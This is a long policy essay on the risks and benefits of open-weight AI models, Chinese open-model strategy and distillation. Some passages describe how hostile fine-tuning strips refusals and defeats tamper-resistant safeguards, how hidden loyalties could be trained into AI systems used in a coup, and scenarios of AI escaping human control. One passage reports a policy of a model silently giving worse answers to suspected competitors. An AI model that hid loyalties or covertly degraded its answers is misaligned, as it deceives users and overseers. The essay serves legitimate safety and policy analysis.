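Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering people or more than doubling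 their success rate.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models are now more than a year old, and the trial didn't include trained biologists, who might gain more from the same help. It also compared AI with the internet rather than open models with closed ones.

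Developers of closed models have become less sure that their systems are harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic could respond with filters and monitoring. If an open model reaches the same level a few months later, its developer will face the same uncertainty with far fewer ways to respond.

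### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The industry letter of July 2026 argued that broad access helps defenders, who need models as good as the attackers'. This is plausible in software, because a fix is as easy to copy as an attack. Once someone finds a flaw and the maker issues a fix, everyone who installs it is protected from attacks that rely on that flaw. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including Linux. The investigators at Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 after closed tools refused to help them.

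But defenders can also benefit from a closed model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Those organisations had about five months before criminals could download anything comparable. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selective access gives defenders a longer head start, but it lets a private company choose which defenders get the model, and the company may leave out a small bank or a hospital abroad.

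Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and an attacker needs only one that they leave open. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won (92 million dollars) on information security last year, yet Shinhan took over 15 hours to notice its breach, Hana nearly 42 and Kookmin almost 68. Better models would have helped them little without people and procedures to act on the results. The Threat Actor paper cites an early survey of experts, most of whom expected AI to favour attackers at first. Defenders could still gain the advantage over a longer period if they repair flaws faster than models find new ones.

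The argument for openness is much weaker in biology, because protection against a disease can't be sent out like a software update. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people. Open models may well speed up development, but they do little for the other steps.

### Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026

The best-known reply to the letter relies partly on this difference. Anthropic published the reply under the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

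His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression at home. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military and security services.

His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open models may carry a higher risk here because their developers lose control of them. But he says banning American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce this risk, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

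He proposes three measures instead of a ban. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with exemptions for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities. He wants this testing to be global and thinks China might agree to it, since biological weapons threaten China too.

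Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In his example from biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme for Covid-19 showed. He says rigorous tests, rather than assumptions, should settle such questions.

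Anthropic sells closed models, and Chinese open models compete with them on price. Two of the three measures, export controls and action against distillation, would hold back those competitors, so they serve the company's interests as well as its stated aims. Testing requirements would apply to Anthropic too, although it already tests its models and could absorb the cost more easily than a small rival. The statement does reject the ban that would have protected American AI companies most directly.

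Chip controls mainly address the first fear, and Amodei says they help with the second only indirectly. Testing addresses the second, but the statement doesn't cover what should happen to an open model that fails. If its developer then has to keep the weights private, the policy amounts to banning the release of some open models, though the ban would be narrower than the one Amodei was answering. There is also disagreement about whether misalignment is a danger specific to open weights. Concordia AI and Zhipu left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

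### Safeguards inside the weights

If users can switch off a filter and train away a refusal, the remaining option is to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Developers can try to do this by removing texts about the dangerous subject from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on data without texts relevant to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

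They then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of the relevant text, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and larger models may learn more from the few harmful texts that a filter misses.

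Filtering probably works less well for hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill. Moonshot reports that removing cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the model's score on a demanding security test by less than ten percentage points. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training, during which its cyber ability improved more than the company expected. Filtering the original training texts wouldn't have prevented the model from gaining skills at that later stage.

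Another approach, tamper resistance, tries to make the model hard to retrain. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that those attacks would fail. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, re-examined this method and a similar one, and found that small changes in how the fine-tuning was run could defeat the safeguards. In some cases, a different set of random choices was enough. A defence that stops the attacks its designers anticipated may still fail against others, and the designers can't repair it after release.

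Amodei's statement mentions modular training as a promising method, including joint research by Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio. The method aims to confine a dangerous skill to one part of the network during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. In an earlier experiment, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did this with biology knowledge in a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with an older method that erases knowledge after training. The extra work would discourage an amateur far more than a well-funded group.

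Methods like these make misuse harder, which reduces marginal risk if most attackers are short of money, skill or time. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should develop such safeguards and share them with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. His proposal addresses a problem that no single developer can fix, which is that attackers can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the job. A carefully filtered Kimi offers little protection if an unfiltered GLM can do the same work.

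## Do open models protect against domination by a company or a government?

Some added misuse might be worth accepting if open models prevented something worse. The most serious possibility is that a company, a government or a faction within one uses AI to gain so much power that nobody else can remove it. In a 2024 essay, Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, called the concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI and argued that only decentralising access to the technology could reduce it.

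### Seizing power without followers

Nobody has ever ruled a country alone. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep collecting taxes, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The elite units assigned to the assault refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

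Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that very capable AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, the people who control those systems need little cooperation from anyone else. They could openly build systems that obey only the head of a company or state. They could also secretly build such a loyalty into systems that everyone trusts, such as an official's AI assistant or a military drone. Or they could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack while their opponents have only weaker systems. The argument concerns systems more capable than any in use today.

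Open weights mainly protect against one group having exclusive access to a model. They don't stop a general from using obedient drones. They help a little against hidden loyalties in a model, since outsiders can test it once it is published. However, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. An army is also unlikely to publish the weights of its own systems.

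Exclusive access can arise without a plot. *The coup that arrived early* (2026) applies the argument to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's selective release of Mythos Preview. The essay accepts that the intentions appear genuine, but notes that a small coalition controls access to abilities that Davidson and his co-authors consider useful for a coup.

### What widely held weights would change

Suppose the leaders of an AI company help a president stay in office illegally. If the president's side uses AI to look for flaws in the electoral commission's computers, the commission can use a downloaded model to find and fix them first. Governors, opposition parties and foreign allies can also use one to work out what the president might try next.

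Judges and journalists would also have a source of advice that the president's allies don't control. A closed developer can change its model's answers without anyone noticing. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes an Anthropic policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, objects more to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make than to the policy itself.

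Anyone who downloads a model can check that the file hasn't changed since they downloaded it. But the model still contains whatever its developer trained into it, so a court that uses AI would be wise to consult models from several developers.

Open models also have no single off switch, unlike Anthropic's models in June 2026. A government that wanted to silence its critics could order the developer of a closed model to cut off their access, but it couldn't disable copies of an open model on thousands of private machines. It could still order domestic hosts to drop a customer, so people who run the model on their own hardware would have the most protection.

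CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the more modest claim that open models make an extreme concentration of power in the AI industry less likely, because they let more people use and study AI without relying on a few rich companies. For open models to protect against a coup, its opponents would also need models that are good enough and enough machines to run them.

### Head starts and numbers of copies

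A lag matters more when the leader is improving faster. If the useful work an AI system can do doubles every *d* months, the leader's systems can do 2^(L/d) times as much as those of a follower *L* months behind. For a lag of four months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, and some invented doubling times, this factor is about 1.3 if useful work doubles every year, 2 if it doubles every four months, and 16 if it doubles every month. Doubling times might become very short if AI took over most of the work of improving AI, and a follower could then fall hopelessly behind even though its lag in months stayed the same.

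A company or government planning to seize power would also have a strong reason to hide its best model. If it did, the real lag would be longer than the measured one.

But a weaker model may be enough for the opponents. A plot depends on secrecy, and such a model might expose it by helping an auditor notice unexplained use of computing power. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders as long as the plotters still need them. Open models that are only a short time behind the leading closed ones therefore give useful protection if AI improves steadily, but much less if progress suddenly accelerates.

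Unequal compute is harder to fix. Suppose a government and its opponents have the same weights, but the government has a million accelerators and its opponents have ten thousand. The government can run a hundred times as many copies, which is a huge advantage in work that can be divided up, such as reading everyone's messages or probing every computer in a ministry. The advantage matters much less to a judge who wants one good analysis of an emergency decree. Equal access to weights could therefore preserve independent advice but do little to change the balance of force.

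### Armies and police can download models too

In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used one of Meta's Llama models to build ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work, although Meta's terms forbade military use. The House committees' report has an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of China's army. Zhipu is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

Release may help weaker states even more. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* argues that North Korea, Iran or Russia may never train a frontier model, but could be very dangerous with an open model a year behind the frontier, because they have armies and skilled hackers. The essay also says combat drones already use open models. This is weaker evidence about large language models, because a drone can recognise targets with a much smaller image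 model.

For most citizens, their own police may matter more than a foreign army. Reading a million private messages a day once took a large staff, any of whom might leak or refuse. A police ministry with an open-weight model needs servers and some technicians, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access to the model. The developer of a closed model could refuse the contract, though it could also accept. Open weights can therefore reduce a government's need for cooperation from staff and suppliers long before AI can replace an army.

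Open models help most against a company that keeps its AI to itself or a foreign government that threatens to cut off supply, and least against people's own government, which already has police, money and chips.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Wide access to dangerous abilities could also lead to the concentration of power that it was meant to prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the underlying worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

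Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom attributes this difficulty to luck. If the easy method had existed, governments could have tried to ban research in nuclear physics, but someone would eventually have rediscovered or leaked the secret.

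Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of abilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody can be confident that it is false.

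The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many people are able to carry one out. If *N* people could do so and each has a probability *p* of attacking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If *p* were one in ten million, an invented figure, increasing the number of capable people from 10,000 to a million would raise the yearly chance from 0.1% to 9.5%, even though each person would be no more likely to attack. Over ten years, the chance with a million capable people would be about 63%.

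Bostrom concludes that general protection against such inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. He also suggests narrower measures for particular dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. This arrangement is much like offering an AI model only in closed form.

Surveillance on that scale would require AI, which would give the state much of the power that Davidson and his co-authors fear. An attack smaller than the one Bostrom describes could be enough to push governments toward such surveillance. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* warns that a single major misuse could quickly turn public opinion and endanger openness.

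The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of Bostrom's argument. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing a rise in the damage that small groups can do with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that people make bad policy when they reason from very unlikely but extreme cases. The lack of an observed rise is reassuring about gradual change, but it can't rule out a sudden jump caused by a black ball.

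An open-weight model would be a black ball only if downloading it supplied the hard part of causing mass destruction. The 2025 laboratory trial with beginners found no significant effect of that kind. Cyberattacks are getting cheaper, but stealing from a bank is far less harmful than killing 15% of humanity. Bostrom's argument therefore strongly supports testing each new model, but gives little reason to withhold today's models.

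### Putting defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warns in *d/acc* (2025) that superintelligent AI built in the wrong ways could bring either doom or permanent human disempowerment. He proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing technology quickly while favouring technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. He thinks defence and decentralisation belong together because a decentralised society discourages attacks on others, according to an Unchained article on his earlier essay.

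Cleaner indoor air is a simple example. It would slow the spread of an engineered virus without anyone monitoring biologists, and it gives its owner no power over other people. Measures like this reduce the damage from an attack, so a society could tolerate more people having dangerous knowledge.

A general-purpose language model is harder to classify because its skills help attackers as well as defenders. Buterin's approach therefore suggests publishing a model only when defenders can make better use of it than attackers can, and spending money on defences before stronger models arrive.

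According to Coinlive, Buterin also proposes making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable, and creating a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" through industrial hardware. Liability could be a heavy burden for developers of open models, who can't see what their users do. A hardware pause could work even after a model's weights are released, since the largest models need large machines. But whoever could trigger the pause would hold a great deal of power, so parties that don't trust each other would need to share the decision.

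### A break-even comparison

Release reduces expected harm if

fall in the chance of domination × harm of domination > added chance of catastrophic misuse × harm of misuse

All the numbers in this table are invented. The probabilities are changes in percentage points over ten years, and the harms are in arbitrary units.

| Case | Fall in chance of domination | Harm of domination | Added chance of misuse | Harm of misuse | Harm avoided | Harm added |
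| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Open models protect less | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Domination is reversible | 0.2 | 300 | 1 | 100 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Misuse is more likely | 0.2 | 1,000 | 3 | 100 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Release helps the dominant side | −0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

With the starting values, release avoids twice as much harm as it adds. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of domination by 0.1 percentage points (1 × 100 ÷ 1,000), so it adds more harm than it avoids if open models give less than half the assumed protection. Changing any other input by more than a factor of two can also reverse the result, but the protection is the least certain input. Nobody has measured it, and it could be negative if open weights mainly help police forces or provoke heavy surveillance.

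The prospect of a rival's release reduces both changes in probability. If it reduces them by the same proportion, the better choice stays the same, but the choice matters less.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar comparison in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), using his own estimates. He guesses that releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed and well protected. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. An added chance of 0.33% a year would account for all 100,000. He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of release are that large.

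He still concludes that release would probably do more good than harm. His main fear is that AI itself will escape human control, which he thinks has roughly a 30% chance. He believes open models reduce that danger by helping outside researchers study AI safety and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He adds that greater awareness would also make it harder to use AI in a coup.

This result depends on the size of the feared catastrophe. Greenblatt expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across possible futures, or about 1.6 billion people. Release would therefore offset a year of extra pandemic deaths if it lowered that toll by one part in 16,000. No study could detect so small an effect, and release might raise the toll instead, since it also helps outsiders make AI more powerful. Greenblatt acknowledges the uncertainty and refuses to campaign for release, which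 he says would mean "a large tax in blood" for a doubtful benefit.

He says release would probably do more harm than good once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. It would also be harder to justify if he trusted companies and governments to handle the later dangers.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, a developer could withhold its largest model and publish a small one without losing much of the research benefit. Greenblatt's comparison would favour release less strongly, though better tools may since have made large models easier to study.

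### Other checks on power

Greenblatt notes that open models would be much less valuable if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed ones. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), by the Berkeley computer scientists Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez, builds a broader proposal on the same idea. They say people wrongly assume that the only options are to trust a few companies or to release everything. They consider the fears of unsafe AI and of consolidated power both legitimate, and want institutions that provide a middle option between secrecy and unrestricted release.

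Several closed developers already let other organisations evaluate their models, but the companies decide who gets in, what the evaluators may examine and how much they can publish. Asawa and Gonzalez want independent rules for these decisions, and secure ways for trusted researchers to study a model's internal workings. Inspectors with that access could look for hidden loyalties, which an ordinary customer has little chance of finding. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this arrangement to medicine, where private companies develop drugs but regulators and outside researchers help judge them.

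Shared access would deal with exclusive control more directly. A legislature, the courts and several allied governments could all use the same advanced model, without giving criminals a copy they could alter. Davidson and his co-authors favour this kind of sharing. The difficulty is deciding who gets access, and Glasswing left that decision to Anthropic. According to 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks relying on one private company for the security of essential infrastructure "is not a tenable equilibrium". A court that might one day have to rule against a president would need a legal right to use the model, preferably on servers the president couldn't switch off.

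Public research institutions would spread knowledge of how the most capable systems work. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that governments can't regulate AI well while nearly all the experts work for AI companies. They point out that even when nuclear weapons programmes were secret, enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy. Konwinski, who commented on a draft of their essay, proposes a research commons with its own compute, staff and access to advanced models. Chatham House also called for more public investment in supercomputers and AI research.

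Money is the main obstacle. Konwinski estimates the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He accepts that a commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes scarcity would encourage new methods. Asawa and Gonzalez want governments, companies and philanthropists to guarantee the funding permanently, because earlier laboratories with similar ideals turned to commercial investors when their costs rose. A government that provides most of the money could also pressure the researchers, so several independent funders would be safer than one.

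These arrangements carry less risk of misuse than releasing weights, and they could give a few institutions access to stronger models than the public can download. But they work only while those in power respect them. A government that seized control could dismiss the inspectors, cut off the courts' access to the models and close the research institute within days. It couldn't recall a published model, but its opponents would have only that ageing model and whatever computers they could keep running.

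## Why do Chinese developers release their weights, and would Beijing stop them?

People who rely on open models, whether for cheap AI or as a check on power, need developers to keep publishing new ones. In 2026, most of the strongest open models come from a handful of Chinese companies, and the Chinese government could forbid them to publish. The companies and the government favour openness for different reasons, and either could stop supporting it even if the other did not.

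### What the companies gain

A Chinese developer with few advanced chips has to divide them between serving customers and training its next model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives this as one reason why start-ups publish their weights. Suppose a developer has enough chips to serve a million customers, but five million people want its model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can host the model for the four million it would otherwise turn away, and the model becomes better known. The developer loses income only from customers it could have served itself but who choose another host.

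American companies have far more money for chips. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. (Bank of America's estimate for China was much higher, at $98 billion.)

Publishing weights also helps an unfamiliar company win trust abroad. A foreign bank that would not send its data to a server in Beijing can run the model itself. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with bringing Chinese developers trust, brand recognition and users around the world, at the cost of revenue. The developers may have less revenue to lose at home, because Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software.

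A well-known model also attracts staff and investors. MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, became known through its widely downloaded models. It raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day. Investors may have wanted shares in any AI company, but MiniMax's practice of giving models away evidently didn't deter them.

Developers can improve on each other's work too. DeepSeek trained a small reasoning model on top of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, turned another Qwen model into a video-captioning tool, which became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Alibaba can learn from such work if the developers publish it, but it can't count on them to do so.

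These motives are weaker for Alibaba than for a start-up, because it has a large cloud business with its own servers to fill. Earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service, which Webster thinks was most likely for commercial reasons. It then published the weights of its Qwen 3.8 "Max" models, but asked hosts for a share of their revenue. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November it had withheld the weights of its newest flagship.

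### What the government wants

The Chinese government has supported open technology since at least the early 2000s, when it funded Red Flag Linux, an operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows. Its 2017 AI plan, 2021 five-year plan and August 2025 "AI+" programme all encouraged open-source platforms. Luong explains that China was a latecomer with limited compute and wanted to avoid depending on foreign companies' technology. Free models also help AI spread through factories, hospitals and offices, which is the main purpose of AI+.

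Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have also invested millions in open-source AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, although data centres there were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Cheap electricity helps developers of closed models as much as developers of open ones, so these discounts support AI in general.

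Luong connects this support with a rise in the number of Chinese open models from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. The American number rose from 213 to 622 over the same period. But Chinese companies would probably have released many more models after 2022 anyway, because they were racing to respond to ChatGPT. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief by Stanford HAI and DigiChina, many of these companies first built on Llama, from the American company Meta. Meta's decision to publish its weights therefore helped start the Chinese open-weight industry.

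On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster, who edits DigiChina, disagrees with observers who took this as a promise that China would keep releasing its best models. The second of Xi's four principles called for security and control, and he ended by urging better safeguards against losing control of AI. The phrase about openness also dates from the 2017 plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

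The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives China a way to promote its models and its rules together. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) names Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Russia and Pakistan among them, and says China wants many more members, mostly from the Global South. China hopes to use WAICO to set international norms for AI, but Chatham House argues that few governments would take this ambition seriously if Chinese models were not good and cheap.

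WAICO membership may come to carry privileges. In October, China's Commerce Ministry promised extra help with the technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* warns that an organisation that can spread models could also ration them.

### The two-loops argument

Luong argues in a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that open models strengthen China through two cycles, one in software and one in industry.

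The software cycle begins when a Chinese company publishes a capable model. Developers around the world download it because it is cheap and they can modify it. Some publish their own versions and explain how they made them. Chinese companies use the best of this work in their next models, so none of them has to pay for every advance alone. The better models then attract more developers.

The industrial cycle begins in, for example, a factory, where engineers train a small open model to spot faulty parts. As they use it, they collect images and measurements that aren't on the internet. They train the model further on this data, and it makes fewer mistakes. It can then do more jobs, which produce more data.

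The software cycle supplies the small models that the industrial cycle uses. These models need relatively little compute, so American chip controls do little to slow the industrial cycle. If most of the economic value of AI comes from small models in factories and warehouses, China could gain more from AI than the United States, even while the United States keeps the most capable models.

There is good evidence for the first part of the software cycle. Qwen already has more offshoots than any other model family, and in late 2025 developers were uploading nearly twice as many new versions of Chinese models as of American ones. It is less clear how much these versions improve the next Qwen. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on an American provider's servers, so Alibaba doesn't automatically learn anything from the questions Airbnb's customers ask.

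There is even less evidence for the industrial cycle. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong that used data from its cameras to improve inspection, reducing equipment repair rates by 20% and saving more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. But this doesn't show that the data improved any model outside the factory, and manufacturers have good reason to keep such data from competitors. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered". The government has tried to encourage sharing by setting up a national register of public data and letting companies count data as an asset in their accounts.

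Luong also reports figures less favorable to China. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its data on China was less reliable. American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites worldwide in August 2025. People downloaded Chinese models widely, but Chinese developers had not yet gained a similar share of the market for finished products.

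Even if both cycles work as Luong describes, only the first gives Beijing much reason to let foreigners download the models. A Guangdong factory could still fine-tune Qwen if the government stopped Alibaba from publishing it abroad.

### Plan, or many separate decisions?

Stanford HAI describes a wide range of companies with different business strategies, some of which may not last. It says government support has played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models but doesn't fully explain it, and may not continue. The House committees that investigated Airbnb and Cursor make a much stronger claim, that China is deliberately making other countries dependent on its models.

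The companies' behaviour fits Stanford HAI's account better. Baidu began with closed models and later published some of its flagships, while Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. If Beijing had ordered leading companies to publish their best work, Alibaba could hardly have kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed. A start-up that lacks chips and wants attention also has reason to release its weights without government instructions.

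The committees can point to China's record with other exports. ChinaTalk describes Beijing's list of controlled technologies as a collection of dependencies that Beijing can use against other countries. Recent additions are mostly methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, areas where China dominates world production. Foreign governments are also paying for work on Chinese models. In March 2026 Rakuten released what was then Japan's largest model, partly funded by a government programme, and its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3.

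But publishing a model is a poor way to make other countries dependent. China can stop shipping gallium, but it cannot take back Rakuten's copy of DeepSeek V3. If Beijing only wanted control over foreign users, a service it could switch off would work better. A country that builds on Chinese models depends on China mainly for the next version. Beijing could exploit that dependence even if nobody planned it, so the committees' warning could be right even if they are wrong about the motive.

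### Distillation

American officials have another explanation for the quality of Chinese open models. They say the developers copied much of it from American closed models through distillation.

To distil a stronger model, called the teacher, a developer sends it a large set of prompts and collects the answers. The developer discards the bad answers, for example by running any code to check whether it works, then trains its own model, called the student, to produce the remaining ones.

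Copying works best for someone who can see the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The bridge is", the teacher gives "closed" a probability of 60% and "open" 30%. A student that sees both numbers learns from one example that either word is plausible. A student that sees only the teacher's chosen word, "closed", needs many examples to learn the same thing. In the first case, training adjusts the student to reduce

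−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for each possible word *w* and q(w) is the student's. In the second case, it reduces only −log q(w) for the word the teacher chose. Customers of closed models usually see only the text, so they have to learn in the second way.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is still effective. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model, to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. It claimed that one of these, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. Nobody objected, because DeepSeek owned R1. The dispute is about companies that distill a closed model against its owner's wishes.

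In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. The White House's accusation in July concerned a newer model, Fable, and Moonshot denied it.

The dates support the experts who doubted that Fable was the main source of Kimi K3's abilities. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) places Fable's release after an executive order of 2 June. The government order of 12 June took Fable offline until the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, so it could have used the public version of Fable for at most about 23 days in total.

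Moonshot is unlikely to have trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in that time. But it could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time and can make a large difference. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, for instance, improved greatly on GLM-5.2 through later training alone. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models over many months, as Anthropic alleged in February.

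The text that Anthropic alleged Moonshot collected couldn't have supplied most of a large model's knowledge. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges contained 3,000 tokens, an invented but generous figure, Moonshot would have collected about 10 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion, 3,600 times as many. The exchanges could have taught the model particular skills, such as working through a long programming task, and those skills matter a great deal in benchmarks and to paying customers.

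Chinese developers have also made advances that they couldn't have copied from a chatbot's answers. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising a design among the strongest open models in which a very large network uses only part of itself at a time. Whatever training text a developer uses, it has to work out how to train such a model and run it efficiently.

Distillation therefore probably explains some of the last few months of catching up, but not Chinese developers' basic ability to build a near-frontier model. A short lag doesn't prove that they depend on distillation, because independent work could produce one too. It would be better evidence to see what happened to the lag if American companies managed to stop the copying. If Chinese developers depended on it, the lag should grow, most of all in the skills they had been copying.

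### The Commerce Ministry's proposals

Chinese officials have begun to worry about others copying Chinese models. On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had been talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to Chinese models. According to FDD, an American research institute that favours tight controls on China, the talks covered open as well as closed models. The options included simple licences for weaker models, closer control and monitoring of the strongest, and tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models.

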